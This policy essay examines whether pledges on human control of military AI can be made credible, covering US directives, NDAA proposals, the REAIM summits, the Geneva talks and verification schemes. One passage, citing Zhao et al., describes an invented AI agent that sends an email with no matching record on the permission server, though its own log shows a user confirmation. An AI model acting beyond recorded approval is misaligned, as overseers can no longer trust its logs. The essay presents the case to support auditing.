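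The directive has formally survived, but its survival is little evidence of how much it restrains anyone. Russia had to drop Brezhnev's promise before it could openly threaten first use, and Lithuania had to leave a treaty before it could buy landmines. The Pentagon, by contrast, can reduce the human role in many weapons and still call what remains "appropriate". The phrase's vagueness has helped it last through four presidential terms, but it also makes a breach very hard to prove.

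### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the phrase into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Most of the committee's language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others.

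| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon or the president | Congress, by passing another law |
| Approval before development | Three senior officials | The research under secretary |
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | The research under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
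| What officials can waive | The senior review, if the need is urgent | An updated legal review, in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" |

The three-year limit would require officials to review weapons again after their software and surroundings have changed, including some weapons that the directive exempted. But the bill would also remove the policy under secretary from the approvals and leave the final decision to an official whose main job is developing technology.

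The bill bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but leaves that phrase largely undefined. It sorts the weapons into two levels, which it calls levels of human judgment, according to whether a failure would pose little risk to human life or a moderate to high one. It does not say what a person must do differently at each level. Under the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own, but would still decide much of what it means.

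The bill would even allow weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the defence committees. Any one of the committees could object within 30 days. A president would probably dispute this power to object, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

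The committee's own draft, which also contains the nuclear launch ban, is more specific in places. Liang reports that operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The targeting records may be the most useful part, because investigators could use them to find out why a drone attacked a bus, for example, while they could check very little against the word "appropriate".

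The committee took substantial parts of a bill by two Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Democratic Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each offered a rival bill. Liang notes that the committee's text has less detailed protections for Americans against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Congress has therefore come closer to Anthropic's position on weapons than on surveillance, but it would still allow weapons uses that Anthropic refused.

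The House bill does not appear to contain a matching framework. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as more rigid at times, though she thinks both chambers want to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Negotiators could keep the instruction to use more AI but weaken the accompanying limits. The framework does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

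Congress can bargain with Hegseth because he needs a law to create his command in full. The Senate draft already includes a command for robotic systems, so the same bill could give him much of what he wants and limit how he uses it. He could fall back on delegating existing powers, which weakens Congress's position. Limits on funding would be harder for him to work around, and the Congressional Research Service lists restricting funds for autonomous weapons, or for particular military uses of AI, among Congress's options.

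## International declarations on military AI and the Geneva talks

In 2023 the Biden administration asked other countries to adopt rules much like the Pentagon's own. No legislature had to approve the resulting declaration, and the Trump administration let it lapse without needing a vote. The United States has since also withdrawn its support for a series of summits on military AI. In Geneva, talks that might have led to a treaty on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep working until 2028.

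### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on February 16, 2023. The final text lists ten measures that governments "should" take. Senior officials should oversee military AI where a failure could do serious harm. Armed forces should test AI throughout its working life, train users not to trust it blindly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsers also promise to keep meeting and to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

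Steene and Jenks (2023) stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration adds no obligations under international law. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight it calls for, so the United States was largely asking others to do what it already did. Under the declaration, a country's own defence staff should be able to audit its systems, but other countries gain no such right. The February 2023 version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the final text left this out.

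Vice President Harris announced on November 1, 2023 that the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy had 32 endorsers. It had 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), though China and Russia were not among them. The endorsers planned three working groups at the plenary meeting.

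Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that "the process stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, so the pledge survives formally. Compliance is mixed. The Pentagon still requires senior review of many autonomous weapons, but its plan to cut the testing office would make the promise of rigorous testing harder to keep. The United States has also stopped holding the discussions that endorsers promised to continue. Another endorser could have called the next meeting, but apparently none did.

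### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Each summit produced a new non-binding text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
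| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The Hague text was easy to endorse. REAIM (2023) recognised that the use of military AI "differs per state" and called for more discussion. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 governments that endorsed it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Even so, the two largest powers preferred other approaches. The United States presented its own declaration, and China recommended working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

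The Seoul text called for more, including human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. China objected mainly to this clause, according to Just Security. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was apparently willing to make this narrower promise, and may have preferred to make it directly to an American president.

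Of the 85 countries that attended the meeting in Spain, 35 signed a list of 20 principles. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged governments to share information on their oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). More countries joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, so support fell after Seoul, but by less than the first reports suggested.

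The Trump administration does not seem to have published a reason for refusing this text. When it voted against a UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, it argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Those objections do not apply well to the Spanish text, since each government would have carried out the text's principles at home and could have withheld anything sensitive. The administration probably objected less to the wording than to international rule-making of this kind. Its National Defense Strategy calls the "rules-based international order" a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

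China did not officially explain its refusal either. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems should "always remain under human control" and that the UN should help set standards. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a journalist at the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the lead of countries that had developed military AI first. He added that both powers worried about rivals breaking rules that nobody could verify. This is commentary rather than government policy, but it is consistent with the position China took in 2023.

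Smaller countries hesitated as well. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the choice between restraint and keeping up with adversaries a "prisoner's dilemma". *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that the summit ended with no sign of a fourth summit.

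### Lapse by non-renewal

A government that leaves the landmine ban has to give notice and explain itself, and some governments also need a vote in parliament. The United States only had to leave the Spanish text unsigned to drop the commitments it made at The Hague and Seoul. Because its earlier endorsements are still on record and no official repudiated them, opponents at home had no broken promise to point to and no vote to contest. Even voters who care about human control would be unlikely to punish a president for this, so *D*, the penalty at home, was close to zero.

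The timing suggests that the change of US government mattered. Under Biden, the United States endorsed the first two summit texts, led its own declaration and supported the 2024 UN resolution. Within 13 months of Trump's return, it had abandoned all three efforts. But a country can also change its position under the same leader, as China did under Xi when it endorsed the first summit text and declined the next two.

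Individual promises can lapse in the same way. The Spanish summit's text omits the nuclear clause that 61 states endorsed in Seoul, and none of them had to withdraw their endorsement. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. However, an unsigned or missing clause is weak evidence that a policy has changed. Three months after the summit, the Trump administration repeated its promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches in its report to the nuclear treaty conference.

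The summits made the change in the American position visible, because anyone could compare the lists of signatories. Governments had no later version of the Political Declaration to sign or refuse, so its decline attracted less notice.

### How consensus works in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

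The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including one on procedure. In 2025 delegations nominated a president for their annual meeting on the understanding that the meeting would be short. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in a group of government experts. The group's instructions show how slowly the talks have moved.

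| Year of decision | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The group's mandate uses the same verb in 2026 as in 2021, but the task has advanced from suggesting measures or listing elements to drafting a whole instrument. An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a set of voluntary guidelines.

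The experts completed their set of elements on September 4, 2026, after three years of work. ThePrint reported that an earlier draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", wording about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even so, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had raised doubts on the last day that the group would agree on anything.

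### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair a committee at the conference then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A clear majority backed the slower plan when the conference opened on November 16.

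Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally behind closed doors. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an employee of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. By his account, supporters of a treaty made successive concessions to win Russian and American agreement, including replacing a "protocol" with an instrument that had binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft called for the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".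 Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the draft contained neither. The final decision gives the experts until 2028 and leaves open the legal force of their text.

Dropping the word "negotiate" from the mandate mattered less than the dispute over it suggests. The text that Russia refused left open whether the rules would be binding, and it required consensus, so Russia could have negotiated for two years and then blocked the result. Blocking it would have been more awkward under a mandate to "negotiate", though, because Russia would have formally accepted that the talks were meant to produce an agreement.

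The change of government in Washington explains less about the US position in the Geneva talks than at the summits, because the Biden administration also preferred voluntary rules to a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports European diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. All but Israel had endorsed the Spanish summit text, and South Korea had helped found the summits. A government's signature on a voluntary text is therefore poor evidence that it would accept the same limits as law.

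The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded and spoke of a "glass half full or half empty", according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

### A treaty without the major powers, or softer rules with them?

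Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as the countries that wrote the landmine ban did. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, Edwards reports. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 the year before. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could stop it from doing so. But voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon, and some of the 163 would probably not join a strict treaty.

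The case for binding rules is partly moral and partly practical. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, says that better technology cannot fix the problem of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the laws of war. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, worries that criminal groups and other private buyers can obtain autonomous weapons or even build them. A treaty could help even if the major powers stayed out, since its members could ban production and sales on their own territory.

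American restraint on landmines is some evidence that a treaty can influence countries outside it, but American commanders expect much more from autonomous drones than they did from mines. If Russia, China and the United States all stayed out of a treaty, its members would also face the same temptation that led five countries to abandon the landmine ban.

Horowitz and Kahn argue for softer rules in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Armed forces are already using AI in Gaza and Ukraine, and most want to learn how to use it safely. Slow treaty talks could fail to reflect what the systems actually do. At the summits, officers, companies and diplomats can compare methods of testing and training, and countries with little experience can learn from others. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summits take over some of the practical work that the Political Declaration's members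 used to do.

The major powers were willing to accept voluntary texts in 2023, which is the usual argument for such texts, but by 2026 neither the United States nor China would endorse even a non-binding one. Horowitz and Kahn reply that middle powers should carry on regardless of who attends. That is sensible advice for sharing good practice, but it gives up major-power support, the main advantage voluntary texts had over a treaty. Voluntary texts still have a smaller advantage, because allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea will sign them while resisting binding ones.

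Leaving Geneva would also be risky. Just Security expects that if states take autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, they will probably not agree to a second formal process there on military AI more broadly. Opponents can also now argue that a rival negotiation would duplicate the expert group's work. If that group reports on time, the Trump administration will still be in office, with a term that runs until January 2029. A later president could reverse the American position, but Russia would still have its veto.

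## Proposals for making AI pledges harder to abandon

The Geneva experts have until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, and it may not bind anyone. A government that wants rivals to believe its promises sooner can write them into law, explain its procedures to other countries, or let outsiders check part of what it does. However, it is unusually difficult for outsiders to tell whether a government is keeping a promise about AI.

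### Why outsiders cannot see human control

A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the only difference may be the control software, which armed forces would not want foreigners to read. Even if inspectors read it and found nothing wrong, the owner could upload another version soon afterwards. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may sometimes be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon.

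Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable, because methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The same general-purpose model can also both summarise supply reports and rank bombing targets, so finding it on a military network proves very little about how the military uses it.

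Human approval is hard to judge even for insiders. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that when software selects targets for an officer, it has already shaped the decision by the time the officer authorises force. An officer who approves 40 strikes in an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each. The log will contain 40 approvals whether the officer studied the evidence or just clicked through it.

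*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented civilian example. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of permission for it. Under the firm's written policy, that one email disproves the claim, although someone who saw only the agent's log might have believed the claim.

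Zhao and colleagues conclude that a claim can be checked only if it specifies the exact policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed to verify it, and who writes those records. At least one record has to come from outside the system under suspicion, because a log doesn't show events that nobody recorded. Even complete records cannot show what the approver understood. A pledge of "appropriate levels of human judgment" would fail this test because it specifies no records.

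### Attaching a price to the promise

Even if outsiders can't check a government's promise, the government can still arrange to face consequences for breaking it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI, with military AI as one of its case studies. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, it describes two other kinds of signal. *Installment costs* fall in the future, for example when a government commits to funding verification year after year. *Reducible costs* come up front but can be offset later, for example when a government invests in more interpretable AI models, which may spare its own soldiers some mistakes.

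Installment costs, the burdens a government must keep bearing to honour a commitment, probably suit AI pledges best because rivals can see when the government stops bearing them. If a country that admits inspectors every year turns them away, its rivals are warned, which they would not be if a president quietly dropped a summit promise. The drawback is that inspectors learn things the armed forces would rather hide. CSET recognises this tension between transparency and security, and suggests that officials practise sending signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with rivals.

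CSET's examples of tying hands include policy statements and votes in international bodies, and these examples have not held up well. In December 2023, a CSET researcher used President Biden's new executive order on AI to argue for clear signals, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). The order required developers to report very large training runs to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

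### Laws, budgets and notice periods

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force that no Pentagon directive could go below. The group worries less about autonomy itself than about how quickly the military is putting modern AI to new uses. The minimum would give commanders less flexibility, and they would want exceptions, for instance for guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A government determined to weaken the rule would start by stretching those exceptions. Although foreign governments could read the law, they would still not know whether soldiers obeyed it.

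Congress can also refuse to pay for a weapon. In December 1985 it barred the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held off too, and the Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to new low-yield nuclear weapons, but a Republican Congress repealed the ban ten years later at the request of George W. Bush's administration.

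A spending ban works best on something with its own line in the budget, such as an anti-satellite missile. A software update that removes an approval step may cost very little and go unnoticed in a maintenance contract. A government could also pay for it from a classified account, or a company could develop it with its own money and offer it when a war starts. Congress would have a better chance of stopping a large system, such as a network that can send launch orders without a crew.

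A notice period gives opponents at home and rivals abroad time to react before a pledge ends. Congress tried to add one to the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 law required 120 days' warning before a president gave formal notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional. Notice periods are also weaker for AI because an army could write and test new targeting software in secret while the period ran, whereas Finland has to buy or build mines before it can lay many of them.

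### Talking about procedures

Governments can agree on what their promises mean even if they cannot inspect one another. American and Chinese officials could define a "human in the loop" separately for a drone operator and for an officer who reads missile warnings, then exchange descriptions of who checks what before a launch. This would take little effort and would reveal disagreements before a crisis. Either government could evade the agreement by describing rules that its crews do not follow.

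In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose a limited agenda for the official AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026. The two governments would share methods of testing AI models and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable software, without trading concessions or discussing export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also ask each government to send both senior officials and technical experts. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans sent mainly technical people and the Chinese sent diplomats, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

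MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious plans because they think both require too much of governments that barely trust each other. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters including "autonomous military escalation".

They model their proposal on the Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons. They interpret it as parallel restraint, in which each country kept humans in control for its own reasons and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. This interpretation is probably right. Under parallel restraint, a country need not drop its promise when a rival cheats, because it keeps the promise for its own reasons. But if those reasons change, it loses nothing abroad by dropping the promise.

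In 2026 Perry World House launched a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and "different political leaders in Washington" might accept. It doubts that governments can adapt Cold War treaties to three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, so it asks them to try smaller cooperative measures instead. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Concern about AI, by contrast, has created some momentum for cooperation.

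Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. This responds to critics who often say that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. Perry World House adds that companies have already published some of the standards and tests that an agreement could refer to. Those help with ordinary software, but nuclear launch procedures are not commercial products. It also notes that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

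### Incident reports and hotlines

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. A modern version could cover software that reports an attack by mistake. Such notifications would show which kinds of failure occur and could stop a rival from misinterpreting an alert. They would also expose weaknesses, so officials would be tempted to report only what the other side had probably noticed already.

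Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies*, from the American think tank IST, describes CATALINK, a project that aims to build a communications system resilient enough to use in a crisis. But even a reliable system doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could fail in the same way.

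### Visits to nuclear sites and observers at exercises

American and Chinese officials have been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China raised the idea first, in meetings earlier in 2026, and that the two sides talked about American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), relaying Western reports, said the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Atwood and Winkie describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits.

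The talks are informal and have mostly taken place around meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. An American official said Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) stresses that mutual visits would build trust and are separate from the three-way arms control talks Trump wants, which Beijing calls unfair and unrealistic. In March, China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. A retired plant reveals little about current weapons, and even a working laboratory would not show who approves a launch. The visits could still get both governments used to letting the other side in.

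Observers at a nuclear command exercise could assess more directly whether a country is keeping its promise. They could watch officers receive a simulated warning, compare it with data from a second sensor and pass it to someone playing the president. They would learn whether officers make this comparison and how long they get to do it. They might also learn how quickly the country can respond, which would be useful to an attacker.

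A government could follow a careful procedure when observers attend an exercise and a faster one in a war. It could also keep its exercises too small to require observers. A European agreement on military transparency requires countries to invite observers to exercises of at least 13,000 troops, and in 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for an exercise that Western officials thought was several times larger. A leader can also end inspections. New START allowed up to 18 a year, but Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

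### Sealed records of attacks

Altmann's answer to changeable software is to check each attack afterwards. He and Mark Gubrud proposed the method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It works roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
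2. Software turns each record into a short code called a *hash*. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The control station sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it. This proves that the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. The army keeps the records.
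5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks. If a record no longer matches its hash, somebody has altered it.

The organisation could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. If 1 percent of a country's recorded attacks lacked human approval, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one unapproved attack. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, ICRAC, a group of scholars who support a ban, expects such checks to deter violations.

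This calculation assumes that the country records every attack. A government could leave the recorders off the drones it wants to hide, which is why Zhao and colleagues' demand for an outside record is important. The enemy knows when and where it came under attack and can ask for the matching record. Kallenborn adds that investigators can examine crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly chose its own targets, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting to events at once, would also raise suspicion. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and an enemy has reason to invent attacks.

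Altmann considers the cost of the equipment negligible, since armed forces already record remote attacks. His rule has a much larger military drawback, because a drone could not attack after the enemy had jammed its link to the operator, which is when commanders most want it to act alone. The records would also show when an operator had approved each target in two seconds, but they could not prove that an operator who took a minute had thought about the decision.

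### Limits on hardware

Pledges would be easier to verify if they covered something inspectors could see. Altmann writes that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he accepts that they won't give them up soon.

Most technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres, which are also visible. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and describes six ways to check them: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) stresses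 that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He recommends equipment that reveals tampering, because no equipment can be made tamper-proof. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposed schemes and argue that, as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, finding hidden computers will be the first task to become impossible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic in a way both sides could trust.

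| Work | Usable now or soon | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chips and monitoring devices that a state cannot get around |
| Ansari | Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring | Counters inside chips, which need 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more years to spread |
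| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips from a few factories; satellite detection of sites above about 10 megawatts | A reliable way to find smaller hidden sites |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | A schematic design | A way to find computers that nobody has declared |

Nuclear history gives some reason for hope. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems for three types of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems did fail. It extends this "qualified optimism" mainly to AI that needs enormous computing power. A drone's onboard computer may use only a few dozen watts, hundreds of thousands of times less than the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors at data centres might one day be able to tell that a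 rival is training a huge military model, but not whether its drones fire only with human approval.

### Strengthening one promise step by step

Suppose an American president wants to strengthen the promise that "no AI system may decide to launch" a nuclear weapon. Each step below adds to the earlier ones.

| Step | What it adds | Who at home could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | The president makes the promise at a summit | The president, by never mentioning it again |
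| 2. Doctrine | Only the president may order a launch, and two officers must first compare any warning with data from a second sensor | The president or the defense secretary, through a policy review |
| 3. Law | No money for a system that can send a launch order without human action, and 180 days' notice before any waiver | Congress and the president together, or a president whose lawyers call the law unconstitutional |
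| 4. Exchange of procedures | American and Chinese officers explain their checks to each other every year | The president, by cancelling the meeting, or commanders, by describing rules their crews ignore |
| 5. Inspected record | The command seals a log of every exercise, and Chinese inspectors later choose some to read | The president, by refusing the inspectors, or Congress, by refusing to fund the inspections |

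The second step extends the promise to the warnings that reach the president. The third step involves people outside the executive branch. A president would have to win votes in both chambers to repeal the law, and opponents would have months to object.

The third step, the spending ban, would also help most in an emergency. With missiles apparently minutes away, a president could ignore a doctrine, a notice period or a visiting Chinese officer, but could not switch on an automatic launch system that nobody had built. But the ban would not make the president examine a warning properly. Officers would have to practise that check until it became routine, and the exercise logs would record whether they had done so.

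In China, the Communist Party leadership could undo all five steps, since neither the legislature nor the courts would stop it. A Chinese law would therefore reassure Washington much less than an American law might reassure Beijing. The fifth step would matter more, because American inspectors would know at once if China turned them away. The United States and China have taken the first step together, and American doctrine and law cover parts of the second and third.

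### The danger of showing too much

Armed forces object that openness helps an attacker. A log of a nuclear exercise could reveal which officers must take part, how long they need and which communication links they depend on. An enemy could use this to plan a strike that paralysed the command. A government that feared such a strike would have more reason to automate its response, so openness about nuclear command could weaken the pledge it was meant to support.

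Supporters reply that inspectors don't need to see everything at once. Altmann's scheme releases records only after the fighting has moved on, perhaps a year later. Baker and colleagues would use equipment that both sides have vetted to confirm a claim without exposing the data behind it. In nuclear exercises, officials could show job titles and the order of events while hiding names, places and codes. Delay protects drone operations well, because a rival can learn little about next week's attack from records of last year's. It protects nuclear command less, because procedures there may stay the same for years. Governments will probably accept sealed records for drones before they let a rival read any log from a nuclear headquarters.

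### Rules that bind only the honest

Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged in 2013 that agreements to limit weapons always raise the fear that a violator will gain an advantage over a country that complies. A law passed by Congress would not stop Russia from removing the human operators of its drones. An army that kept its country's pledge could lose battles as a result, and voters would not give the government credit for keeping it.

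This objection is more serious for some weapons than for others. If a rival built a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, the United States would gain very little by copying it, because American submarines could still retaliate. But a rival's breach of a pledge on autonomous drones could decide a battle, so such a pledge needs to allow some lawful response.

A pledge could include a clause that suspends the limit if a rival breaks it. The American nuclear testing law of 1992 had such a clause, but India and Pakistan, which were not the rivals Congress mainly had in mind, apparently triggered it in 1998. A safer clause would name the rival, state what counts as evidence of a breach and require a vote before the limit lapsed. Sealed attack records and captured drones could supply some of that evidence. Without such evidence, a government that wanted to abandon its pledge would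 need only to accuse a rival of cheating.
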